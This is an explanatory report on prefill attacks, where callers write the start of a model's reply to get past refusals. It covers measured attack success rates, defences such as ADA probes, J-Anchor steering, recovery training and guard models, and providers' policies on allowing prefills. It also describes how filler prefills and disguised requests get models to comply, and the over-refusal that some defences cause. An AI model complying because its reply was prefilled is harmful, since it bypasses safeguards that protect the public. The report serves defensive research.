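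On AdvBench, 25 prefilled tokens cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%, even for recent models such as GPT-OSS. Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of requests after a 100-token prefill. As the prefills grew towards 2,500 tokens, its refusal rate fell to between roughly 0% and 15%, depending on the set of requests.

Recovery training slows the decline in refusals as prefills get longer. With 500 tokens prefilled, Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests, and a recovery-trained copy refused 58.1%. This is a large gain, given that the training examples turn to a refusal within about the first hundred tokens, but the copy still failed to refuse 41.9% of requests. *Any-Depth Alignment* describes this as an arms race, in which attackers can always prefill more text than the developer trained for.

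Searching for refusal phrases is a crude measure, because a reply that neither refuses nor helps counts as a successful attack. *J-Anchor* used a judge that checked the newly written text for harm and found the same trend. On Llama-3.1-8B, a 500-token prefill succeeded for 90.4% of the StrongREJECT requests, up from 65.2% with a short one.

An attacker who already has 500 tokens of a real harmful answer got them from another source, and may not need a second model. Deep prefills are therefore partly a stress test, but they become a practical attack when the prefilled text is mostly filler. In one published example, the prefill was a generic introduction and the start of an outline, with no usable detail, and Claude Sonnet 4 went on to write more than 4,000 tokens.

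### Asking the model again partway through

ADA relies on a model's signal of harm being much clearer at an assistant header than at the last word it wrote. At each checkpoint, for example after every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds an assistant header to the end of the unfinished reply, as if a new reply were about to begin.

The software can use this copy in two ways. In the look-ahead version, the model writes up to 20 more tokens after the header. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the real reply and shows the refusal instead. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the real reply continues.

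In the probe version, the model writes nothing extra. The software reads the hidden state *h* at one token of the inserted header, in one of the middle layers, and a simple classifier turns it into a probability:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Only the weights *w* and the constant *b* need training. The researchers trained them on about 22,000 harmless and 11,000 harmful conversations, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

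The look-ahead version needs no training, but it works only if the model tends to refuse at a fresh header. It did poorly on a distilled DeepSeek model with weak refusals. The probe still flagged nearly all the deep prefills on that model, so the hidden states contained a signal of harm that rarely led to a refusal.

The probe could have learned partly to recognise one model's way of writing, because its harmful training examples and the test prefills came from a jailbroken GPT model, while the harmless examples came from other sources. Two later results suggest that this isn't the main explanation for its results. The probe also caught harmful replies that models had written themselves after a jailbreak prompt, and it caught most of the prefills that *J-Anchor* took from an abliterated Gemma model.

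### Self-checks and guard models

Two obvious alternatives to ADA are a self-check, which asks the model in plain words whether what it has just written is harmful, and a guard model, a separate model trained to classify requests and replies. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B. The first two columns give the share of 500-token prefills that ended in a refusal or a block. The last two give the share of harmless requests refused or flagged.

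| Method | AdvBench | Lowest of the four harmful sets | MMLU (harmless) | XSTest (harmless) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% | 0.3% | 12.8% |
| Self-check | 99.2% | 95.0% | 3.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 91.0% | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6% | 95.6% | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| ADA, look-ahead | 90.8% | 79.2% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
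| ADA, probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The probe does best in nearly every column, but the XSTest column counts only the replies that each check flagged and leaves out requests that the model refused by itself. Gemma-2-9B refuses 14.0% of XSTest without any check, so adding the probe, which flagged 0.4%, would bring the total to between 14.0% and 14.4%. The researchers say they also measured recovery training by the increase in refusals over the original model, which would put the total for the model with recovery training at nearly 27%.

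The test was also fairly easy for guard models. They received the request and 500 tokens of openly harmful text, so they could block the reply without predicting how it would continue. With a short agreeable prefill, a guard model has to rely on the request until the language model has written something.

Self-checks need the model to give a clear verdict, but reasoning models usually write at length before giving one. In the researchers' tests, this made self-checks ineffective on reasoning models.

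The researchers also tried four jailbreaks that work through the prompt, with a check after every 25 tokens. The table gives the average success rate on 50 AdvBench requests. An attack counted as successful if no check raised an alarm.

| Model | No defence | Self-check | Granite Guardian 3.3 | ADA, look-ahead | ADA, probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
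| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 62.5% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

Granite Guardian missed fewer attacks than the probe did on four of the five models. The probe's main advantages are therefore that it has a lower rate of false alarms and takes less compute to run. The look-ahead version's performance varies greatly between models, and it missed most of the attacks on Ministral-8B.

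### What a check costs

A model keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. ADA reuses these results, so checking with the probe takes roughly 25 milliseconds, about as long as writing one token, and uses 2 to 3 megabytes of extra memory, however long the reply is. A guard model of similar size has to process the whole reply separately, which took nearly 500 milliseconds and used 938 megabytes for a reply of 10,000 tokens.

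The difference grows if the checks are frequent. Checking a 10,000-token reply after every 100 tokens requires 100 checks, which take the probe about 2.5 seconds in total. A guard model that reread everything each time would take around 25 seconds, assuming its reading time grows in proportion to length. A provider might avoid this by checking only once, at the end, but an application that shows text as the model writes it would already have delivered the answer.

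The look-ahead version takes more compute than the probe. With one check per 100 tokens and up to 20 tokens written for each check, the model could write a fifth more text than the user sees.

Both versions can let a few harmful tokens through before the next checkpoint. For prefill attacks, a provider could reduce that number by running the first check right after the prefill, before the model writes anything.

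### Checks on a model that has been fine-tuned

Companies often fine-tune a model for their own product, and this can damage its refusals. Qi and colleagues found that recovery training held up well against fine-tuning on harmless data, but *Any-Depth Alignment* reports a much worse result with prefills. After 50 training steps on ordinary instructions, the rate at which a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused after a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%. With the probe, the refusal rate stayed above 99% even after 1,000 steps.

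The probe was less reliable against jailbreak prompts on the same fine-tuned model. AutoDAN, an attack that generates readable jailbreak prompts, succeeded against the probe 2% of the time before the fine-tuning and 44% of the time after 1,000 steps of harmless training. The fine-tuning had stored its changes in an adapter, a small removable set of weights, and switching the adapter off during the checks lowered the success rate to 34%. A provider that fine-tunes a model would therefore be wise to retest the probe afterwards, and perhaps to retrain it.

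### Trying the check on Claude

Outsiders can't read Claude's hidden states or insert a header into the middle of its reply, so the researchers could only imitate the look-ahead version. They added a second assistant message, containing just the word "assistant", after the harmful prefill. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused at least 90% of the requests at every prefill length.

This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the tests on open-weight models. The researchers couldn't see how Anthropic's software joined the two messages. The stray word might also have worked just by interrupting the text, and they report no comparison with a different word. Kwon's experiments showed that a random disturbance can restore refusals in some models.

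### Restoring the refusal instead of stopping the reply

ADA stops a reply after it turns harmful, whereas the method in *J-Anchor* is meant to keep the model likely to refuse throughout. It builds on the finding that the refusal signal in the model's hidden states fades over the course of a prefill, and it changes those states as the model reads and writes.

The software takes its first reading at the assistant header. The prefill comes after the header, so it can't affect this reading. The software measures how strongly the hidden state points in several directions linked to refusal words and one linked to words for harm. It expresses each score in standard deviations above the average for harmless text, so an ordinary request scores about zero.

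The software first uses these scores to decide whether to intervene. In each of three layers, it takes the larger of the main refusal score and the harm score, then averages the three results. If the average is no higher than 0.75, it leaves the model alone. This check is meant to keep the software from interfering with harmless requests.

For a request that passes the gate, the software sets a target for each refusal direction *i*:

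$$T_i = \rho\,\max(R_i,\,H)$$

Here *Rᵢ* is the refusal score at the header, *H* is the harm score there, and *ρ* is 2 or 3, depending on the model. At each later token, the software compares the current score *zᵢ* with the target and adds whatever is missing to the hidden state *h*:

$$h \leftarrow h + \lVert h\rVert \sum_i \sigma_i\,\max(T_i - z_i,\,0)\,u_i$$

The vector *uᵢ* is the refusal direction, and *σᵢ* converts standard deviations back into the units of the hidden state. Suppose a request scores 1 for refusal and 2 for harm at the header, and *ρ* is 3. The target is then 6. If the prefill has lowered the refusal score to 0.5, the software adds 5.5 standard deviations. Once the model is writing its own text, the software adjusts the hidden state only when the refusal score drops below its level at the header, which is 1 here.

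The restoration target is at least two or three times the model's original refusal score, so the method makes the model lean further towards refusal than it did before the attack.

Adapting the push to the request seems to matter a lot. A simpler defence that adds the same refusal direction to every reply still let 87.5% of 500-token prefills succeed on Llama-3.1-8B. It also made the model refuse 60.8% of the harmless XSTest requests and lowered the model's score on 100 school mathematics problems from 84% to 4%, compared with 87% under J-Anchor.

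The choice of refusal direction matters less. When the researchers replaced their word-based directions with an ordinary refusal direction and kept the rest of the method, 4.5% of the deep prefills succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.3% for the full method. On Qwen3-8B the rates were 17.9% and 11.5%. The real difference may be a little larger, because they had tuned the replacement partly on the results of the same benchmarks, which should have helped it.

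J-Anchor's gate may be a weak point because it depends on the model recognising a harmful request at the header, and the researchers tested only openly harmful requests. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that hidden states for disguised harmful requests are hard to tell apart from those for harmless requests before the reply begins, and become distinguishable only as the reply goes on. An attacker who disguised the request and also prefilled the reply might therefore get past the gate, whereas ADA would have further chances to catch the reply.

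### A rival test of ADA

*J-Anchor* also compares the two methods directly. The table gives the success rate of 500-token prefills on StrongREJECT.

| Model | No defence | ADA, look-ahead | ADA, probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 92.3% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |

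All three stop most of the attacks, and none is best everywhere. The researchers claim a clearer advantage in over-refusal, but this depends on which model judges the replies. They used a classifier called WildGuard for the main results and a DeepSeek model as a cross-check. Each cell below shows the share of XSTest requests counted as refused, first by WildGuard and then by DeepSeek.

| Model | No defence | ADA, look-ahead | ADA, probe | J-Anchor |
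|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% / 6.8% | 40.8% / 11.6% | 8.4% / 6.8% | 7.6% / 7.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 12.0% / 9.2% | 37.6% / 18.8% | 60.4% / 12.8% | 16.0% / 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% / 4.4% | 48.0% / 20.4% | 40.8% / 4.8% | 6.4% / 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% / 2.8% | 25.6% / 12.4% | 21.2% / 3.2% | 5.6% / 5.2% |

When WildGuard judges the replies, the probe makes three of the four models refuse far more harmless requests, while J-Anchor barely changes the number of refusals. When DeepSeek judges them, the probe causes slightly fewer refusals than J-Anchor on all four models. One possible reason for the disagreement is that ADA cuts replies off partway. WildGuard may treat a broken-off reply as a refusal, whereas DeepSeek's instructions were to count any genuine attempt to help as an answer. Half an answer still fails the user, so the DeepSeek figures may make ADA look better than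 it is.

The comparison has other problems. For the look-ahead version, the researchers used a broader list of refusal words on harmless requests than on harmful ones, which makes its over-refusal look worse. No probes were available for Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5, so the researchers trained their own. Those two probes may be worse than the originals, and they seem to have stopped some correct answers to mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-4B's score on 100 problems from MATH-500 fell from 92% to 80% with the probe, and to 90% with J-Anchor.

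Still, home-made probes don't explain all the high figures, because ADA's developers released the Qwen3-8B probe themselves. The safest conclusion is that the probe catches deep prefills on a wide range of models, but its near-zero false alarm rate on Gemma-2 may not hold for other models.

### Examples in the prompt

An earlier method needs no access to the model's hidden states. It uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) used such examples to show models how to refuse after starting to comply. Each example paired a harmful question with a reply that agreed to help, continued with "However" and then refused. Safety recovery examples follow the same pattern, but they go into the training data instead of the prompt.

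The tests used six prefilled tokens on nine small open-weight models of the time. Any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a successful attack. The last column shows results for a version that varied the wording of the examples.

| Model | No examples | Examples of plain refusals | Examples of turning back |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Falcon-7B | 92.7% | 42.3% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 90.4% | 91.0% | 4.6% |
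| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 88.8% | 4.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 29.8% | 24.2% | 9.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.5% | 93.1% | 60.8% |

Examples in which the reply refused from the first word often had no effect, and on Llama-3.1-8B they seemed to make matters worse. They show a model how to begin a reply with a refusal, but a prefill has already supplied the beginning. Examples in which the reply began to comply and then refused worked well on most models, though on Mistral-7B the attack's success rate rose from 18% with two prefilled tokens to 61% with six.

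These results are for AdvBench. The defence was much weaker on SorryBench, which covers a wider range of topics. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the success rate only from 57.3% to 53.1%. Xue and colleagues suggest that the method works best when the examples resemble the request. The defence was also weaker when they combined the prefill with a jailbreak prompt. On Vicuna-7B, a prefill alone succeeded against the defence 10% of the time, according to a model acting as judge, and the three attacks that added a jailbreak prompt succeeded 72% to 78% of the time.

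The drawback mentioned in the title is over-refusal. Most of the models became noticeably more likely to refuse harmless questions, and larger models did no better. A handful of examples seems to teach a model to stop and refuse, but not when to do so. The examples also lengthen every prompt, and Xue and colleagues found that eight gave a reasonable balance between protection and length.

### Filters outside the model

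Providers can also run filters around a model without announcing them, so outsiders have to infer their presence from the results. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, used one model to rewrite a prefill after each failure. The attack succeeded for 99.6% of AdvBench requests on DeepSeek V3, 22.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's replies often broke off after a few words, and the researchers suspected that an external filter was ending them.

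If they are right, part of Claude's apparent resistance came from the service rather than the model. But a model can also end its turn early, and a filter that reads the output should have stopped other attacks too. When Li and colleagues combined their prefills with a method that rewrites the request and hides it in a made-up scenario, the success rate rose to 76.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 85.8% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Any filter must have missed most of those replies, perhaps because they were disguised as well.

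A filter's input matters as much as its accuracy. A filter that checks only the user's message misses the prefill, and one that checks only the newly written text may receive just the second half of an answer, which can look harmless without the first. A guard model avoids both problems if it checks the request, the prefill and the continuation together.

### Can a model notice that the words aren't its own?

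A model that recognised tampering with its reply, as some recent Claude models may do, could detect prefill attacks without extra software. But this check would be easier to fool than a check for harm, because an attacker can imitate the model's style, as Struppek and colleagues did with GPT-OSS-120B, and can often collect samples of that style by sending harmless requests.

A model that detected a prefill would still have to determine whether the reply was becoming harmful, because many callers prefill replies for harmless reasons.

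### Who can run these checks

The company that runs a model can use any of these methods, whether the model is its own or an open-weight one. A business that builds on another company's API can add a guard model or a self-check, but not ADA's probe or J-Anchor, which need the model's hidden states. Examples in the prompt are less useful to such a business, because an application that controls the whole prompt can usually stop its users from writing the start of the reply. They make more sense for a provider that accepts prefills and can add the examples on its own servers, where callers can't remove them.

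Someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave out these checks, which are part of the software around the model. Doing so takes less effort than the fine-tuning needed to undo recovery training. *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges this limit and recommends its method for services whose operator controls the software. A developer that releases a model's weights can publish a trained probe with them, but can't make anyone use it.

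## Which providers let callers start the reply, and why

A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop prefill attacks by not letting callers start the reply. OpenAI doesn't allow prefilling, but DeepSeek offers it as a feature. Anthropic used to recommend it but no longer allows it on its newer models.

### How services treat an unfinished reply

When the last message in a request has the assistant role, the server can continue the message, treat it as a finished turn, ignore it, or reject the request with an error. Prefilling works only if the server continues the message.

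| Service | What it does with a final assistant message | Basis and date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4.6 and later | Rejects the request | Own documentation, February to November 2026 |
| Anthropic, earlier models | Continues the message | Own documentation, November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Starts a new reply | Outside researchers, 2026 |
| Google, Gemini models | Depends on the interface | Outside tests, 2026 |
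| Google Vertex AI, Claude Opus 4.6 | Rejects the request | Outside test, 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the model | Outside test, 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure, GPT-4o models | Accepts the message, but may not continue it | Outside test, 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Continues the message if the caller sets a flag | Own documentation, in use in 2026 |
| Ollama, vLLM and TGI (self-hosted) | Accept the message by default | Outside test, 2026 |

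Most of the outside tests come from Do's work for Trend Micro. They show how a few models behaved in one company's setup, which may differ from a provider's general policy. For example, Do found that requests ending with an assistant message failed for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B on Bedrock, and lists the whole service as blocking prefills. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted prefills on Bedrock, and Sonnet 4.6 rejects them.

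The evidence on OpenAI is also partly indirect. Do lists OpenAI's API as rejecting prefill requests, but accessed the GPT-4o models only through Azure and cites a forum post for OpenAI's own policy. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* reports instead that OpenAI's main endpoints start a new response. Under either account, callers can't write the start of the reply.

Do's requests to Azure went through a proxy, a program that can change a request before passing it on, so Azure's acceptance of the final message doesn't show what the model received.

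Ollama, vLLM and TGI are programs that load an open-weight model and answer requests to it. According to Do, none of them checks the order of messages by default. A server can accept a final assistant message without having the model continue it, but whoever runs the server can always set up a true prefill.

### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's older guide called prefilling a "unique ability" that Claude gave its users and said that "a few prefilled sentences can vastly improve Claude's performance". Its sample code called a model from June 2024. The guide's old URL now leads to Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview*, which doesn't mention prefilling.

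Anthropic dropped support for prefilled assistant messages in Claude Opus 4.6, according to the *Claude Platform release notes* entry that announced the model on 5 February 2026. Sonnet 4.6 followed on 17 February with the same restriction. A prefilled request to either model returns a 400 error, the standard web code for an invalid request.

Anthropic says in its prompting guide that most tasks that once used prefilling no longer need it, because its models have become more capable and better at following instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 adds that prefilling was "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models", but it describes the removal of prefilling only as part of a change to the API and doesn't give misuse as the reason.

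Callers can still forge earlier turns after the change. Anthropic calls these forged turns "full-turn" prefills and the kind it removed "partial-turn" prefills. The company reports that Opus 4.6 is still vulnerable to the full-turn attack, though less so than other models.

Models older than Claude 4.6 still accept prefills, but only the Claude 4.5 models remain on Anthropic's own API. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from that API. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 30 November 2026 as Sonnet 4.5's retirement date. Anthropic's commitment to keep Opus 4.5 runs only until 24 November 2026. Its commitment to keep Haiku 4.5 ran only until 15 October, although its November documentation still lists Haiku 4.5 as a current model.

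Models that Anthropic retires from its own API sometimes remain available on other services. When Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku in February, it noted that the model was still available on Bedrock and Google Cloud.

### Software that broke

The removal surprised some developers. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained that there was no deprecation period, the notice companies usually give before withdrawing a feature. Existing code kept working on older models, so developers saw the error only when they switched to a new one. But anyone with prefills scattered through a large program had to find and replace them all before upgrading.

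The error also affected people who weren't trying to prefill. In *Bug*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that long sessions with Claude 4.6 models failed partway. They suspected that the tool was saving an incomplete assistant message and sending it as the last turn. One user lost 130 paid credits without getting any output, and another lost 500.

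Do recommends that services reject requests ending with an assistant message and expects this to have "no impact on normal usage". If the users' diagnosis is right, Antigravity is a counterexample. An AI agent working on a long task may produce many messages without a person replying, so its software can easily send a request that ends with an assistant message. That software would need a simple fix to work with services that reject such requests.

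### A later restriction with a different purpose

Later in 2026, Anthropic also restricted how callers can edit conversations that contain Claude's reasoning. The two changes are easy to confuse because both limit what a caller can put in the model's context.

Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks". The caller can't read them but sends them back with each new request so that Claude can use its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, some users edited the messages before a block to make Claude decrypt its reasoning and print it. They could then train another model on the reasoning, a practice called distillation.

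The API now checks that the system prompt, tools and messages before a thinking block have not changed since Claude produced the block. If they have, the request fails unless the caller has chosen to have the affected blocks removed. For Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every account.

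Anthropic gives distillation as its only reason for this change. The check covers only what comes before a thinking block, so a caller can still add invented assistant messages to a conversation that has no thinking blocks.

### OpenAI's stated reason

OpenAI has been more direct about why it doesn't offer prefilling. In a developer forum thread, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, users objected to text that OpenAI was adding to their prompts. An OpenAI engineer replied that prefilling would be very useful for prompt engineering, but that the company had no plans to allow it because "it's so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training". The engineer added that OpenAI was withholding this control for safety, not to simplify the product.

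Ted Sanders of OpenAI gave the same reason as the forum post in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Sanders urged Anthropic, which still allowed prefilling, to stop. Sanders wrote that OpenAI had disabled the feature for safety, despite knowing that customers loved the control it gave them. As far as Sanders knew, no model could defend perfectly against prefilling. The forum post isn't a formal policy, and Sanders may also have written it, so the post and the comment aren't necessarily independent evidence.

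Sanders also argued that if every major provider disabled prefilling, none would lose customers to a rival that offered it, and that the longer some providers kept offering it, the more likely the others were to offer it too.

In a reply, someone apparently from Anthropic gave one reason for allowing prefill: "we think Constitutional Classifiers are robust to prefill". These classifiers are filters that Anthropic runs alongside its models to catch certain kinds of dangerous content. They don't depend on the model's willingness to refuse, so a prefill that gets past the model's refusal may still be caught by the filter.

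The two positions are compatible, because Sanders was concerned with the model's own refusals, which prefills weaken, and the response to Sanders was about filters, a separate layer of protection. But filters cover only particular subjects. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, for example, mentions a biology classifier and a cybersecurity classifier. On subjects that no filter covers, a service that accepts prefills has to rely on refusals that the caller may be able to bypass.

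### What developers can use instead

Anthropic lists five common uses of prefilling and suggests a replacement for each. The last column of the table compares each replacement with a real prefill.

| Use of a prefill | Suggested replacement | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing a format such as JSON | Structured outputs, which make the reply follow a set format | Better, since it controls the whole reply |
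| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system prompt, with software to remove any introduction that remains | Nearly as good |
| Resuming an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks the model to continue | Less exact |
| Reminding the model of context in a long conversation | A reminder in the user's message or in the output of a tool | Usually as good |
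| Avoiding a mistaken refusal | A clearer prompt | Works only if the model then agrees |

Prefilling a curly bracket makes a model start writing JSON, but the model can still make a mistake later and produce output that other software can't read. Structured outputs prevent this by enforcing the format to the end. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) introduced the feature in November 2025, and it came out of beta a week before Opus 4.6. So the best replacement for the most common use of prefilling was available before Anthropic removed prefilling.

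Prefill is harder to replace when the caller wants to resume an unfinished reply. With a prefill, the model continues directly from the last token, even in the middle of a word. If the caller instead quotes the unfinished text in a user message, the model starts a new reply, which may repeat the last sentence or begin with a remark about continuing. The developer's software then has to join the pieces.

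ProAndMax wrote a small package that converts each prefill into a system prompt instruction to start the reply with the same words. Developers don't have to rewrite their programs, but the model chooses its own first token and may not comply. That also makes the instruction safer than a prefill, as Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed.

People who used prefills to get past mistaken refusals now have to rely on the model making fewer of them. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 mistakenly refuses requests less often than other recent Claude models, not counting refusals by external filters. If the model refuses a nurse's question about a lethal dose, the nurse can rephrase it but can no longer use a prefill to get past the refusal.

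### Output formats can also fix the opening

Some replacements for prefilling give the caller partial control over how a reply starts. To guarantee a format, the software usually works out at each position *t* which tokens the format allows. Call this set *A*ₜ. The software gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

$$P'(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[y_t \in A_t]}{\sum_{v \in A_t} P_M(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

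Suppose an application classifies product reviews and allows the model to answer only "positive" or "negative". The model might give those words probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001, because it would normally begin with a full sentence. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. This keeps the ratio between the two words but discards how unlikely the model was to write either one.

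If the format allows only one token at some position, that token's probability becomes 1, however low it was before. A format that allows only one token at each of the first *k* positions therefore forces the reply to start with those *k* tokens, just as a prefill does. An API that rejects every final assistant message still lets callers choose the opening if it accepts arbitrary formats and applies them from the first token.

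Most formats leave the model more freedom than this. A JSON object has to start with a bracket, but if it has a free-text field, the model can write its refusal there. The risk is greater if the format supplies wording that implies agreement or offers a list of answers with no way to decline.

Epifantsev and colleagues' experiment with hazardous multiple-choice questions suggests that leaving a model no room to refuse matters, although only the prompt required the model to answer with a letter. In Trend Micro's test, GPT-4o resisted all the basic statements of agreement. Its few failures, according to Do, came from prompts that presented the request as a formatting or repetition task. Neither experiment used software to enforce the format, so both are indirect evidence about this route.

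A provider can reduce the risk without giving up structured outputs by limiting how much fixed text a format may contain, letting the model reason freely before the format applies, and providing a way to refuse outside the format. For example, when a classifier declines a request to Claude Opus 5.5, the API reports the refusal in a separate field, so the refusal doesn't have to fit the caller's format.

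Anthropic has also withdrawn a related control, forced tool use, which required the model to call a tool (a function such as a web search) instead of replying in ordinary text. Anthropic ended this for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Opus 5.5 doesn't support it either. Developers can still describe in the prompt when to use a tool and require any call to follow a set format, but the model decides whether to make one. Anthropic lists the removal as a breaking change in Opus 5.5 and gives no reason for it.

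### What researchers lose

Outside researchers have used prefills to control the format of their data, to look for hidden goals and to measure how well safety training holds up when a reply starts badly. They can no longer do this with the newest Claude models. They can still invent earlier turns of the conversation, but this method was weaker than prefilling in Li, Phuong and Tan's work on hidden goals.

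Anthropic kept prefilling for its own tests. Before releasing Opus 4.6, it ran an automated audit in which another model conducted about 2,400 investigations, questioning Opus 4.6 to look for harmful or deceptive behaviour. Anthropic let this auditor prefill unfinished replies because this can provide "some modest additional value" in getting the model to describe itself. It told the auditor to prefill less than in past audits and use more invented conversation turns instead.

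Anthropic also told the audit's scoring model that behaviour after an unfinished prefill doesn't represent an opportunity for real misuse and shouldn't count towards many of the scores. This makes sense for estimating what customers can do through the public API. But it means those scores are of little use for predicting how Opus 4.6 would behave if someone could prefill its replies, for example after stealing its weights, and outsiders can't measure this themselves.

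A provider could reduce this loss by offering prefilling only to approved researchers. Anthropic already has a programme that gives outside researchers access to retired models, so this wouldn't be unusual. The provider would have to decide whom to trust, and a stolen researcher account would become more valuable to an attacker.

### Blocking compared with training and filtering

An API that reliably rejects requests containing an unfinished reply prevents prefill attacks, however many times an attacker tries. Training a model to resist these attacks offers less certainty, because an attacker who can retry may eventually succeed even if each attempt has only a small chance.

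A block also takes little computing time, because the server only has to check the role of the last message. A tester can confirm that the block works by sending one harmless request. A filter has to interpret the reply, which takes more computing time and causes some false alarms.

However, a block on prefills works only where a provider enforces it, and the same model may be available from its developer, two or three cloud services and proxies run by other companies. Because a change of settings or provider could make the attack possible again, Do recommends testing a model with prefills even if its current API rejects them.

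Blocking prefills also doesn't fix the model's shallow refusals. Unlike recovery training, it doesn't protect against adversarial suffixes or unusual sampling settings, which exploit the same weakness.

A provider can close some of these routes through the interface too. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if the caller changes the main sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. This restriction blocks attacks that depend on changing those settings, whether or not that is its purpose. Callers can still send invented turns and adversarial prompts, so even a model with a strict interface needs training and filters.

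The case for blocking prefill is strong for a closed model with structured outputs, because most developers lose little and the provider removes an attack that takes almost no skill. The case is weaker if the service lacks good replacements for prefill, or if its customers need to resume replies exactly. Such a provider could keep prefill and run a filter that checks the request, the prefill and the continuation together, but it would rely on the filter to catch what the model no longer refuses.

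### Why blocking can't protect downloaded weights

The rule against unfinished replies is part of the server software, so anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave it out, as they can a filter. Struppek and colleagues point out that closed models typically have external defences, while open-weight models must rely mainly on safeguards within the model.

Do advises companies that run open-weight models to add the check themselves. This is good advice for a company whose customers send requests to its server, because the check stops those customers from prefilling replies. It can't stop someone else from downloading the same model and running it without the check.

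This also limits Sanders's proposal for an agreement among the major providers. An agreement could protect their closed models, including the most capable ones, which attackers can reach only through the providers. But it couldn't cover people who have their own copy of an open-weight model, so the developer of such a model has to build any protection into the weights before releasing them.
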